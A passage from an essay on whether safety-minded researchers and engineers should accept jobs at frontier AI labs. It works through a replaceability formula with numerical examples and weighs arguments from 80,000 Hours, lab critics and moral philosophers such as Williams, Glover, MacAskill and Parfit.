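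Comparing one company with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because its history and reputation stay much the same. The Future of Life Institute lowered OpenAI's grade from C+ in December 2025 to C in July 2026, and OpenAI closed Mission Alignment in between. But over the same period, OpenAI overtook Anthropic to lead the category for assessing risks, partly because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the departures of 2024 had ruined its safety work, although testing was not Superalignment's purpose. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the departures that summer.

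Anthropic's record is a reason not to assume that a large safety staff can hold a company to its promises. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its models approached certain danger thresholds. Its safety researchers may have opposed the change and lost, agreed that pausing alone would achieve little while rivals carried on, or kept the pledge in place longer than a less concerned staff would have. An outsider can't tell which without knowing what they argued for inside the company.

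## Whether replaceability argues for or against joining

A candidate with an offer has to make one decision from several uncertain estimates. Combining them in a formula makes it easier to see which ones could change that decision.

### A formula for the decision

The formula has six inputs. All except q are in units of good per year.

- v_hire is the safety benefit of the person's work at the lab minus the harm it does by speeding up AI.
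- v_runner-up is the same figure for the runner-up.
- q is the headcount effect, which appeared as h in earlier formulas. Here it is the probability that the lab would leave the post empty.
- w is the value of what the runner-up does if the lab doesn't hire them, including any displacement chain.
- o is the opportunity cost.
- e covers outside effects, such as those on recruiting, rival labs and the person's later career.

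If the person accepts, they do v_hire at the lab, the runner-up does w somewhere else, and the outside effects add e. If the person declines, they do o elsewhere. There is then a probability of 1 − q that the lab hires the runner-up, who does v_runner-up there and gives up w. Otherwise the runner-up does w, exactly as they would have if the person had accepted. The person's choice therefore changes what the runner-up does only with probability 1 − q. Subtracting the second world from the first gives:

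impact = v_hire − (1 − q)(v_runner-up − w) − o + e

The opportunity cost should be adjusted for replaceability, just as the impact of the lab job is. A researcher who subtracts what the runner-up would have done at the lab, but counts all of their own work at a non-profit, will be biased towards the non-profit. How much this matters depends on the alternative. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), a podcast interview, Todd mentioned that METR had 20 useful projects in mind and enough staff for two or three. An engineer who turned down a lab to join METR would probably do work that nobody else was available to do, so o would be close to their full direct impact there. For a fellowship with a long waiting list, o would be much lower.

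### A safety role

Suppose a researcher would do 8 units of good in a safety role and 5 in their best alternative, while the runner-up would do 6 in the role and 4 elsewhere. Suppose also that there is an even chance the lab would leave the post empty if the researcher declined, and that there are no outside effects. Displacing the runner-up would lose 6 − 4 = 2 units, but there is only a 50% chance that the runner-up would have been hired, so the average loss is 1 unit. The researcher's impact is 8 − 1 − 5 = 2 units, so they should accept.

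The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, before the impact fell to zero.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the impact is zero |
|---|---|---|
| v_hire | 8 | 6 |
| v_runner-up | 6 | 10 |
| w | 4 | 0 |
| q | 0.5 | None (the impact is 1 if q is 0, and 3 if q is 1) |
| o | 5 | 7 |
| e | 0 | −2 |

The decision depends most on the researcher's own output and their opportunity cost. An error of a quarter in the first estimate or two-fifths in the second would reverse it. The runner-up would have to be considerably better than the researcher to reverse it. Small errors in several estimates can also combine to reverse it. For example, if v_hire is 7, w is 2 and o is 5.5, the impact is −0.5.

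In this example, the headcount effect can't change whether accepting does good or harm, because the runner-up would do nearly as much good elsewhere as at the lab. It becomes decisive when the runner-up would do much less good elsewhere. If w is 0, accepting does harm whenever q is below 0.5. If the runner-up would do 4 units of harm elsewhere, q has to be above 0.7 for accepting to do good.

Someone who concludes that the runner-up has no good alternatives should check whether the same is true of themselves. Suppose w is 1 and q is 0.2. The impact is −1 if the researcher's alternative is worth 5, but 3 if it is worth only 1. More generally, if o and w are equal and there are no outside effects, the formula becomes v_hire minus a weighted average of v_runner-up and w. Accepting then does good whenever the researcher would do more at the lab than the runner-up would, and more than in their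 own alternative, even if they are easy to replace.

### A capabilities role

Suppose an engineer has an offer for a capabilities role in which they and the runner-up would each do 5 units of harm. The lab would certainly fill the post, so q is 0, and there are again no outside effects. The formula gives −5 − (−5 − w) − o = w − o. The engineer's opportunity cost is 3 in the table.

| What the displaced engineer does | w | Impact of accepting |
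|---|---|---|
| Leaves AI for work with no effect on the risk | 0 | −3 |
| Does the same work at a rival, as an extra person | −5 | −8 |

In the first case the harm cancels and only the opportunity cost remains. In the second, the AI industry has one more engineer than it would have had, and all 5 units of harm remain. This is true whether or not the first lab would have filled the post, because the displaced engineer does the same harm either way.

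The second case probably fits most finalists better, since an engineer who nearly gets a job at a frontier lab can usually find other work in AI. If w is −2.5, to allow for the chance that the rival would have hired someone else anyway, the impact is −5.5. It is also −5.5 if the displaced engineer would leave AI but the lab had an even chance of leaving the post empty.

Replaceability reduces both the good an engineer does by taking a useful job and the harm they do by taking a harmful one, so what they would otherwise do matters more to the decision. Even if the runner-up would have done just as much harm, the engineer still needs a reason to accept. They could donate much of their salary, gain skills they later use for safety work, or free the runner-up to do something better than the engineer would have done otherwise.

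### Discounting benefit and harm alike

v_hire and v_runner-up each include a benefit and a harm. A candidate who discounts the job's harm because someone else would do the job must therefore discount its benefit too, unless the runner-up differs from the candidate more in one than in the other.

Suppose the safety researcher's 8 units are 12 units of benefit minus 4 of harm, and the runner-up's 6 are 10 minus 4. If there is an even chance that the lab would otherwise hire the runner-up, the researcher adds 12 − 5 = 7 units of benefit and 4 − 2 = 2 units of harm. The last column below also includes the 2 units that the runner-up is expected to contribute elsewhere and the opportunity cost of 5.

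| Calculation | Benefit | Harm | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount both | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Discount only the harm | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Discount only the benefit | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Depending on whether they want the job or feel uneasy about it, people can discount only the harm, which can make the job look more than three times as good as it is, or only the benefit, which can make it look worthless.

The harm and the good a hire does warrant different discounts for replaceability. How much a hire speeds up AI depends mostly on their technical skill, whereas the safety benefit also depends on what they notice, which projects they choose and when they object. If two candidates are equally skilled but only one worries about AI risk, they may do the same harm but very different amounts of good, at least in jobs with a lot of discretion.

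A difference in skill has the opposite effect. Suppose a safety-minded engineer is a fifth more productive than the runner-up and so does 6 units of harm where the runner-up would have done 5. To offset the extra harm, the engineer has to do at least 1 unit of good that the runner-up wouldn't have done.

The rule also applies to later benefits. 80,000 Hours thinks that the skills and contacts people gain at a lab can matter more than their direct impact early in a career. But if people use that experience to get a safety job that would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good, they should discount the later benefit too. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule out taking a harmful job to prepare for a useful one, but it is wary of the idea because people can use this argument to justify unethical actions. In the capabilities example, the experience would have to be worth more than 3 units a year even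 if the harm cancelled completely.

### Choosing by role

80,000 Hours considers some jobs in safety research, governance, release policy and information security to be among the highest-impact available to people who suit them. It recommends avoiding most others, including research on more powerful models, design, fundraising and human resources, unless the person has great confidence in the company's leaders. It makes some exceptions, such as an operations job that helps a safety team coordinate with the rest of the company.

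This advice mainly sorts jobs by whether v_hire is positive. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. Leaving it out means setting q to 1, so the safety role would score 3 instead of 2, and the capabilities role −8 instead of −3 or −8. Neither score changes sign, which gives some support for leaving replaceability out.

Leaving out replaceability can give the wrong answer when the lab has many good applicants who would do little elsewhere and the candidate has an unusually good alternative. In the earlier case with w at 1, q at 0.2 and o at 5, this gives 3 when the answer is −1. A talented junior researcher with an offer from a short-staffed non-profit might be in this position. Government institutes may offer similar opportunities, because they can't match the labs' pay and so find it harder to recruit.

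The harm from speeding up AI is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours notes that slower progress now could lead to faster and more dangerous progress later, because computing power may keep accumulating in the meantime. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, objected that the labs' orders encourage chipmakers to produce more. If Ellen is right, a slowdown at the labs would also slow the growth in computing power, and this reason for discounting the harm is much weaker.

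More recently, 80,000 Hours has emphasised what people can do once they have a lab job. Its *What should you do next?* (2026) tells lab staff that they have rare influence that may soon disappear. In one of its examples, OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, and the company responded with clarifications and commitments. In another, Jade Leung, who once led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Leung's work there belongs under e, since it came after the lab job. 80,000 Hours chose to list these successes, so they don't show how often a lab job leads to this kind of influence.

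### Good work at a harmful company

In November 2025, Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but he was less sure than he wanted to be. He did not think this question decided whether he should work there, as long as his own work would do good. He knew people working on safety at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful, and he believed they were right to be there.

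On outcomes, the formula supports him, because it has no term for the lab's total value. That value matters only to the extent that one employee makes the lab more effective. Carlsmith acknowledged this in a footnote, writing that an employee by default strengthens whatever effect the institution already has, though their particular work can outweigh this.

Suppose a lab does 1,000 units of net harm a year and a researcher's own project does 8 units of good. If the researcher also makes the whole lab 0.1% more effective, that adds 1 unit of harm, and v_hire is 7. The researcher would have to make the lab 0.8% more effective to cancel the project's benefit, which is a lot for one person at a company of thousands. A fundraiser at the same lab has no safety project to offset the harm, so whether that job is worth doing depends largely on the company's overall value.

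Carlsmith also questioned the value of his own work on Claude's constitution. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey such a document, so improving the text might not reduce the danger much. Writing that a model must not take over the world is much easier than building a model that complies. He gave this argument some weight but still thought the work was worth trying. If the argument is right, v_hire is small even if nobody else would have written the same document.

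Much of his remaining uncertainty was about whether he could do better work elsewhere, which he thought was the most likely reason he would leave. He wasn't confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but he thought it was plausible enough to justify finding out.

Trying a job can be worthwhile even when its expected value is no higher than the alternative's. Suppose a job is equally likely to be worth 9 units a year or 1, the alternative is worth 5, and replaceability makes no difference. Over four years, the alternative gives 20 units. Someone who tries the job for a year and then takes the better option can expect 5 units in the first year and 7 in each of the other three, or 26 in total.

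Those extra 6 units depend on whether the alternative is still available and whether the person is willing to leave. Commenters asked Carlsmith why he would accept Anthropic shares when his work might require him to recommend something costly for the company. He agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and for his family, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

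### The case that safety research at labs does harm

Ellen rejects even the safety roles, arguing in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) that engineers make AI systems more complex and more connected faster than researchers can find general ways to contain them. Safety research also makes products easier to sell, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers under competitive pressure can move employees to work they never agreed to do. Visible safety work also helps a lab recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers, which critics call safety-washing.

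If safety research can't keep up, its benefit falls towards zero but not below it, so Ellen's conclusion depends on the harms. Suppose the researcher and the runner-up would each do 4 units of harm and no good. If q is 0.5 and the runner-up would otherwise leave AI, accepting adds 2 units of harm. With an opportunity cost of 5, the total impact is −7. Most of the case against accepting comes from the useful work the researcher gives up, because replaceability reduces the harm Ellen describes as well as the benefits others hope for.

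One commenter made a similar reply, arguing that if a safety-minded person turns the job down, someone less skilled and less concerned will take it, and the safety-washing will continue only slightly less effectively. People in an organisation also tend to converge on shared beliefs, so it helps to have someone there who argues persuasively that AI is dangerous.

The commenter would extend this to capabilities roles, because safety staff may not see everything a lab is developing, and colleagues can easily dismiss a warning from someone whose whole job is safety. But the displaced engineer may do the same work at a rival. The safety-minded engineer would then have to do enough good by speaking up to make up for all 5 units of harm as well as the opportunity cost. The reply is more convincing for safety roles, where the displaced candidate is more likely to do something useful.

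Ellen answered that treating joining as an individual decision was too limiting. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs and said the labs had not taken safety seriously enough, a whole community might see the need to restrict the labs. Ellen would prefer the jobs to go to less talented people with less impressive reputations.

The number of people who refuse matters, as it did when OpenAI staff threatened to resign in 2023. Suppose 100 researchers each do 1 unit of work at a lab, and the lab could replace any one of them with someone who does 0.9. If one refuses, the lab loses 0.1 units. If all 100 refuse together and the lab can find only 40 substitutes, it loses 64 units, not the 10 that multiplying the loss from one refusal by 100 would suggest. Whether that would be good depends on the value of the work, and a single candidate can't attribute the whole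 loss to their own refusal unless it would persuade the others to refuse.

Ellen's argument is therefore stronger against an organisation that recommends lab jobs to thousands of readers than against one person who accepts an offer. In another exchange, Ellen argued that safety staff improve a lab's image more than its safety. A critic doubted that investors or regulators could tell how good a safety team was. If they can't, one more good researcher would barely affect the lab's image, though a famous one might affect it considerably.

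80,000 Hours disagreed with Ellen and said that a lab job, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some of its readers. But it removed one of the advertisements Ellen had complained about, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original posting.

In a parallel discussion on the EA Forum, a commenter asked Ellen whether it would be better if nobody at the labs worked on safety. Ellen would welcome employees who narrowed the uses a lab designed its models for, as engineers do in other industries. But Ellen wanted labs not to hire for nearly ceremonial safety jobs and to admit that they were scaling recklessly, and expected them to do neither. That expectation weakens the argument as advice to a candidate, who should compare accepting the job with the probable result of declining it, in which the lab hires someone else and keeps presenting itself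 as careful.

The commenter replied that even a ceremonial job could have some value. Its holder could keep track of what the lab was doing, talk to capabilities researchers every day, leave a written record of concerns and be in place if the company's politics changed. Ellen's view depended on whether employees would expose bad practices. An OpenAI whistleblower has since testified to a US Senate committee about AI safety, which is some evidence that employees will, but a single case is weak evidence of what a typical hire would do.

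### What one more researcher can add

In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025), Joe Rogero also advises against joining. Rogero works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He thinks most safety work at labs helps them keep scaling or gives them an excuse to do so, while leaving the hard problems unsolved. He doesn't expect one more researcher to improve the odds much, even one who resists the company's incentives.

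Rogero identifies three assumptions behind the claim that "someone else will do it anyway", which correspond closely to parts of the formula. They are that the person wouldn't speed up AI more than the runner-up would, that their work would improve safety, and that they have no better way to help outside the lab. He accepts that the first may be true but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job. He doubts the second, and he thinks people who assume the third are giving up on policy too easily, because many policymakers are privately worried and the US public largely supports regulation.

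His point about alternatives is the most persuasive. Anyone who can get a research job at a frontier lab is probably already good enough to do strong research elsewhere, so people with offers tend to give up valuable work by accepting. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which a researcher wrote just before joining a lab's safety team, adds that most promising safety agendas began outside the labs. But it points out that some research needs a lab's unreleased models and computing power, and that a lab's own staff can influence its systems more directly. A researcher whose work depends on these advantages could be much less useful outside.

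Even if one person won't improve the odds much, that doesn't settle whether they should join. A commenter replied to Rogero that raising the chance of success from 20% to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. Another asked how much harm would cancel that gain. Suppose the labs have a 20% chance of making superintelligence safe, and independent researchers would have an 80% chance if they had enough time. Suppose also that the two chances are independent and that one success is enough.

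The extra 0.01 percentage points at the labs help only in the 20% of cases where the independent researchers fail, so they raise the overall chance of success by 0.002 points. Speeding up the labs gives independent researchers less time, which matters only in the 80% of cases where the labs fail. The hire's work therefore does net harm if it lowers the independent researchers' chance of success by more than 0.0025 points (0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002).

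Replaceability doesn't change how the gain from joining compares with the loss if the runner-up resembles the hire. If the runner-up would have produced nine-tenths of both, the hire adds only the remaining tenth of each, so the ratio of gain to loss stays the same.

The assumption that one success is enough is more doubtful. A solution from independent researchers prevents a disaster only if the labs use it. One commenter thought the labs would need their own alignment researchers to do this, while Rogero thought capabilities staff could probably apply a published solution if it was good enough. Current methods need a lot of adaptation to each new model, so the commenter is probably right unless researchers find a much more complete solution.

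Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that much of the disagreement over lab jobs comes from different estimates of the risk. People who think alignment research has no hope of working see an indefinite pause as the only option, and a lab job doesn't help bring one about. Those who think AI will arrive regardless, and that humanity will probably survive it, are much keener on working at the labs.

Suppose a researcher's work does 20 units of good if alignment research at labs can succeed and none if it can't, and does 4 units of harm either way. If p is the probability that it can succeed, v_hire is 20p − 4. That is 8 if p is 60%, zero if p is 20%, and −2 if p is 10%. Two people who agree about the runner-up and the headcount effect can therefore still disagree about whether the job does more good than harm, because they have different estimates of p.

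Todd would find it scary if nobody at the top labs worried about safety, and ideally wanted a few such people at each. But he thought most people who disagree with a company's mission leave within a couple of years. He also warned that it is convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous company that pays extremely well. He wanted anyone who joined to have a concrete strategy and a reason it had to be carried out inside a lab.

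### What to ask the lab

An applicant can't ask a lab for the value of v_runner-up, but can ask questions that narrow the range for most of the inputs.

| Input | Question | Answer that favours joining |
|---|---|---|
| q | What will you do with this post if I decline? | Leave it empty or start a new search |
| v_runner-up | What would I do that the other finalists probably wouldn't? | A specific project or an uncommon skill |
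| w | Do the other finalists mostly work in AI safety? | Yes, and they have other good options in the field |
| v_hire | Who chooses my projects, and can a manager move me to product work? | The safety team, and only with my agreement |
| e | What may I publish, and may I work with people outside the company? | Most safety results, and yes |

It is better to ask the team the last two questions than to ask the company. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says that Anthropic's interpretability team generally does not collaborate with outsiders or discuss unpublished research, while Anthropic's alignment science team and Google DeepMind's interpretability team are more open. The same source warns that freedom to speak publicly varies greatly between labs, and that colleagues' disapproval can limit it even when no rule does.

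Applicants should also ask about past decisions, because managers may sincerely promise things they can't guarantee. Todd recommends looking at whether a company made the hard choice in particular cases and kept its commitments. An applicant could ask when a safety finding last delayed a release, how much computing power the team asked for and how much it received, and whether the company has moved anyone from safety to product work against their wishes. Former employees can help check the answers, since current staff tend to believe in the company's decisions.

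An applicant can ask which documents the company will want them to sign when they leave, whether they could lose shares they have already earned, and when they can sell those shares. The answers should be in a written agreement.

To estimate o, applicants can ask the same questions of the employer they would otherwise join, including how long its offer will remain open, which matters to anyone who plans to try the lab for a year. Todd suggests that people write down in advance what would make them reconsider and share it with friends willing to challenge them.

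## Whether it matters morally that someone else would do the job

The formula for deciding whether to join a lab counts only outcomes. Even if it favours accepting, a candidate may feel that some work is wrong to do, regardless of who else would do it. If a runner-up would take the job anyway, accepting it causes less harm, but philosophers disagree about whether this also excuses the person who accepts.

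### George and the chemical weapons job

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who needs work. George's wife has to work, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes it. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and the job will go to someone without such scruples who would probably push the research "with greater zeal".

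A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their effect on overall well-being, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, he argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. This idea is incompatible with utilitarianism. If George knows that refusing will lead to a worse result, then under utilitarianism he is responsible for that result, even though his rival brings it about.

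Williams compared George with Jim, a traveller who meets an army captain about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought that Jim probably should shoot, but that utilitarians reach this answer too easily. If Jim refuses and the captain kills all twenty, Jim has not made him do it. Jim's refusal only leaves the captain free to act on his own intentions.

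Williams connected this with integrity, which roughly means acting in line with one's deepest commitments. George's revulsion is part of how he recognises that the work is wrong. A consistent utilitarian would treat that revulsion as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against a salary. Williams thought that anyone who saw their moral feelings this way would lose their integrity "in the most literal way".

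Jonathan Glover replied in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He argued that people can overrule a moral feeling without losing their integrity. Someone repelled by animal experiments may consider the experiments' medical value and decide that the first reaction was exaggerated. Glover also worried that people who protect their own moral purity often harm others by doing so. He retold a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire. When other sinners cling on, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and the onion breaks.

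A safety-minded candidate is in George's position if they think nobody should build advanced AI, but not if they want someone to build it carefully. Candidates who think nobody should build it have a deep commitment against working at a lab, and even a safety role may feel like a betrayal to them. Williams's argument gives them a reason to refuse the job regardless of who would take it instead.

### Leaving nobody worse off

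MacAskill was willing to grant that George should refuse, but argued that many controversial careers are different. In his main example, Sophie considers working as an engineer for a petrochemical company so that she can donate much of her pay. The company's emissions slightly harm everyone in the world. If she declines, another engineer will do the same work, so her taking the job adds no emissions, and she may even find ways to reduce them. Her choice leaves nobody worse off and benefits the people who receive her donations. MacAskill wrote that if we could ask the world's poorest people, every one of them would want her to take the job.

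Like climate change, an AI catastrophe threatens nearly everyone. The argument that accepting the job leaves no one worse off works only if the hire does no more harm than the runner-up would have, and the runner-up does no harm elsewhere. Both conditions often fail in capabilities roles, and people are then worse off because the hire accepted.

A hire can also change who suffers without changing the total harm. Suppose an engineer's work helps criminals rob one group of people, while the runner-up's version would have helped them rob a different group of the same size. The first group could reasonably complain that the engineer made them worse off, even though other people would otherwise have lost the same amount.

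MacAskill recognised this problem in the case of a trader whose speculation in wheat makes food prices less stable for the poor. He replied that the trader foresees the harm but doesn't intend it. He compared a trader who avoids the most damaging deals to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. A trader who does at least as much harm as the replacement would is more like someone who bombs a weapons factory to end a war sooner, knowing that some civilians will die. In that second case the benefit has to be much larger than the harm, so saving 101 people would not justify killing 100 civilians.

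MacAskill offered two historical figures as test cases for anyone who disagrees. Oskar Schindler ran factories that supplied the Nazi army and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels opposed capitalism and hated working for a capitalist firm, but his salary paid for Karl Marx's research and printing. Most people admire Schindler, and MacAskill thought Engels showed more integrity by staying at the firm than he would have by refusing to work there.

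Cases like Schindler's show that working for a harmful organisation isn't always wrong. But Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. An engineer who deliberately worked inefficiently at a lab would have to hide it from colleagues for years. Glover considered a weapons scientist who does just enough work to avoid dismissal, and warned that constant deception in one part of life is hard to keep out of the rest. Most safety-minded engineers would try to do the job well, since they need their colleagues' respect. Schindler is a better precedent for someone in a safety role at a reckless company, because that person's official job is to reduce the harm.

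### Harm that would have happened anyway

In his 2015 post for 80,000 Hours, Todd gave an example against using replaceability as an excuse. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim a moment earlier. The victim loses only a few seconds of life, but hardly anyone would accept "he was about to die anyway" as a defence.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a similar case with a different answer. Someone has tricked a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. A second person can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that will kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought the second person should do it, because it saves a life and leaves the poisoned man no worse off. In Todd's example, shooting early achieves nothing. Together the two cases suggest that replaceability can at most remove a reason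 against doing something harmful, and that the person still needs a good reason to do it.

Many non-consequentialists would reject even this, because they believe everyone has a right not to be killed that still holds when somebody else is about to violate it. Even MacAskill did not apply his argument to what he called reprehensible careers, such as contract killing or child trafficking. He thought a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do such work, and that doing so would give philanthropy a bad name.

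The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* objects that these reasons don't distinguish a drug dealer from a banker. People who do terrible things often think they are good, and the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses, schools and health centres. If the only test is whether someone else would do the job worse, no job is ruled out.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a clearer boundary in the comments. He thought replaceability can excuse someone whose ordinary work contributes to harm only indirectly, through a larger system, but not a hitman, who violates people's rights directly. Most lab jobs would fall on the permitted side. A critic of the labs could reply that exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent itself violates their rights.

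The post answers with a different case, in which ten hitmen each give the same victim a dose of poison too small to kill, but the ten doses together are fatal. None of them could have killed the victim alone, but all of them seem to have done something terrible.

### What large numbers hide

Glover tries to explain in his essay why arguments of the form "it makes no difference whether I do it" are so tempting. In the essay's best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's meal. Before a second raid, the bandits begin to have doubts, so one of them proposes that each bandit take one bean from every plate. Every plate holds 100 beans, and nobody notices the loss of a single bean. They do this, and the villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit believes he has harmed no one.

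Glover concluded that we should divide such harm among the people who cause it instead of counting each contribution as zero. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that each bandit has still taken 100 beans, which is one villager's lunch. The same applies to a lab employee who brings a dangerous model forward by an hour, because the effect on each person is tiny but falls on billions of people.

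Glover treated replaceability as a separate problem. An extra bean always makes some difference, but one more vote for a candidate who is already winning makes none. A job that the lab will certainly fill is more like the vote. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't settle the matter. If everyone took only weapons jobs that equally qualified people would otherwise take, nothing may change. Asking the question without considering what other people will do can also lead to dangerous choices. For example, a country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then find that no other country has.

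Glover thought the best reply to the weapons scientist was to look for overlooked effects of refusing the job. A scientist who refuses on principle may make such work slightly less respectable, and can campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. Refusals can also build on each other in what Glover called a spiral, as when falling support for a small party discourages its remaining voters. But he admitted that these effects won't always be large enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

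### Five candidates for one post

Suppose five equally good engineers are finalists for a capabilities role that does 10 units of harm a year. The lab will offer them the job one at a time until someone accepts, and it has no other candidates. The harm is prevented only if all five refuse, since otherwise one of them takes the job and all the harm still happens. An engineer who expects any of the others to accept can truthfully say that refusing would change nothing, and all five may be in this position.

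Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of each individual act. He imagined two people who shoot him at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither makes him worse off, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

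If all five engineers are willing to take the job, the smallest group that could have prevented the harm is all five. The one who accepts therefore acts wrongly, even if refusing would not have prevented the harm. Oddly, the other four also belong to the group, although they only applied. Björn Petersson points out that if taking part in a harmful group differs from adding to the harm, we need to know what makes someone a member. Someone might be a member because of how their act relates to the others' acts, or because it helps cause the harm in some other way.

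Parfit later wrote, in a rough and unfinished draft called *What We Together Do* (1988), that the mistake had been his. The two killers act wrongly together, but it doesn't follow that each of them acts wrongly. Whether to blame someone depends on what they had reason to believe when they acted. If each killer thought he was the only one shooting, his attempt at murder is enough to condemn him.

On this later view, an engineer should ask how likely the other four are to refuse. If refusing has no downside, even a slight chance that they will is a good enough reason to refuse. The table shows how much harm one engineer would prevent on average by refusing.

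| What the other four do | Chance that all four refuse | Harm prevented by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 10% chance of refusing | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| Each has a 50% chance of refusing | 6% | 0.6 |
| Each has a 90% chance of refusing | 66% | 6.6 |
| All four decide alike, with a 50% chance of refusing | 50% | 5 |

The first three rows assume that the engineers decide independently. In the last row, each of the four is still only 50% likely to refuse, but they all decide the same way, so one engineer's refusal prevents eight times as much harm as in the second row. Engineers with similar training who have read the same career advice may well decide alike. An engineer who is convinced by an argument for refusing has some evidence that the others will be convinced too.

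Refusing usually means giving up some good. If the engineer would do 1 unit of good by accepting, perhaps by donating, refusing is better only if there is more than a 10% chance that all the others will refuse. If they decide independently, each would have to be more than 56% likely to refuse.

A public refusal can change these probabilities. If it raised the chance that each of the other four would refuse from 50% to 70%, the chance of an empty post would rise from 6% to 24%. The five could also agree that each will refuse if all the others do. Parfit thought such agreements could work among people who trust each other, but that large groups would rarely be unanimous. Finalists for a lab job usually don't know who the other finalists are.

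### When everyone leaves a good job to someone else

People can make the same mistake about useful work. Parfit imagined 100 trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. If five people are available, one should leave and save ten lives elsewhere. If only four are available, each should stay, even one who could save 50 people elsewhere, because all 100 miners would die if anyone left. Dividing the credit equally gives the wrong answer in both cases, because a share of 20 lives looks better than saving ten in the first, and a share of 25 looks worse than saving 50 in the second.

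Suppose a lab has one safety role, and any of five safety-minded researchers could do 10 units of good in it. If none of them wants the role, the lab will leave it empty. The researcher who receives the first offer could do 5 units of good elsewhere, and the other four could each do 4.

| The fifth researcher's choice | What the others do | Total good |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | All four do their other work | 10 + 16 = 26 |
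| Declines | One of them takes the role | 5 + 10 + 12 = 27 |
| Declines | Nobody takes the role | 5 + 16 = 21 |

If each of the other four researchers has an independent 50% chance of declining, someone will almost certainly take the role. Declining then gives an average of 26.6 units, so the fifth researcher should leave the job to the others. But if all four have read that safety hires are replaceable, and there is a 50% chance that they all decline together, the average from declining falls to 24 and the fifth researcher should accept. Each of the others is as likely to decline as before, but because they are all following the same advice, the role is much more likely to go unfilled if the fifth researcher also declines.

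In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi takes the more forgiving view that people share the duty to improve the world. Each person has to do a fair share, which doesn't grow when others fail to do theirs. Cholbi's example is Gina, a biochemist who would enjoy a university research job but could do more good by lobbying for a drug that saves premature babies. Several of her classmates could do the lobbying too, so Cholbi asks why Gina in particular has to.

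This protects people from endless demands, and it's a sensible answer to anyone who thinks they must take the most useful job they can get. But all five researchers could do their fair share elsewhere and still leave an important post empty. Cholbi's argument is weaker in that case, because it relied partly on others being able to do the work. Cholbi thought it might be reasonable to require Gina to lobby if she were the only person who could do it successfully.

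### What this means for safety and capabilities roles

One willing person is enough to fill a useful post, but a harmful post stays empty only if every candidate refuses it. Candidates who ask what they should do as a group can therefore act on the answer more easily when the job is a safety role. Safety-minded applicants can all apply without an agreement, and whoever gets the offer can ask whether the lab has another good candidate before turning it down.

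Considered as an individual choice, taking a safety role is permissible on most of these views as long as the work itself is useful. MacAskill's critics object to doing harm, and a safety hire mostly reduces harm. Williams's argument is an obstacle only for those who believe the lab shouldn't exist. This fits Carlsmith's view that a person can do good work at an institution that does harm. Considering similar candidates as a group adds a reason to accept when many of them might decline, and a reason to decline when many of them want the job and the candidate has unusually good work available elsewhere.

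A capabilities role is harder to defend on either view, partly because the person who would otherwise have been hired may do the same harm elsewhere. On Parfit's earlier view, an engineer who takes the job is wrong to join a group that together does harm, even if the post was certain to be filled. On his later view, the engineer may accept if others almost certainly would and the job lets the engineer do some good.

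The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's earlier view for a different reason. It argues that when an act makes no difference to the outcome, whether it is wrong depends on the person's intentions. This would favour an engineer who takes the job to pay for safety research over one who doesn't care about the risk. But both might build exactly the same model, so a good intention shouldn't reassure anyone else.

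The puzzle of the five engineers arises only when the lab has a fixed number of posts. Under threshold hiring, it is false that someone else would do the job, and the engineer is responsible for the harm on any of these views.

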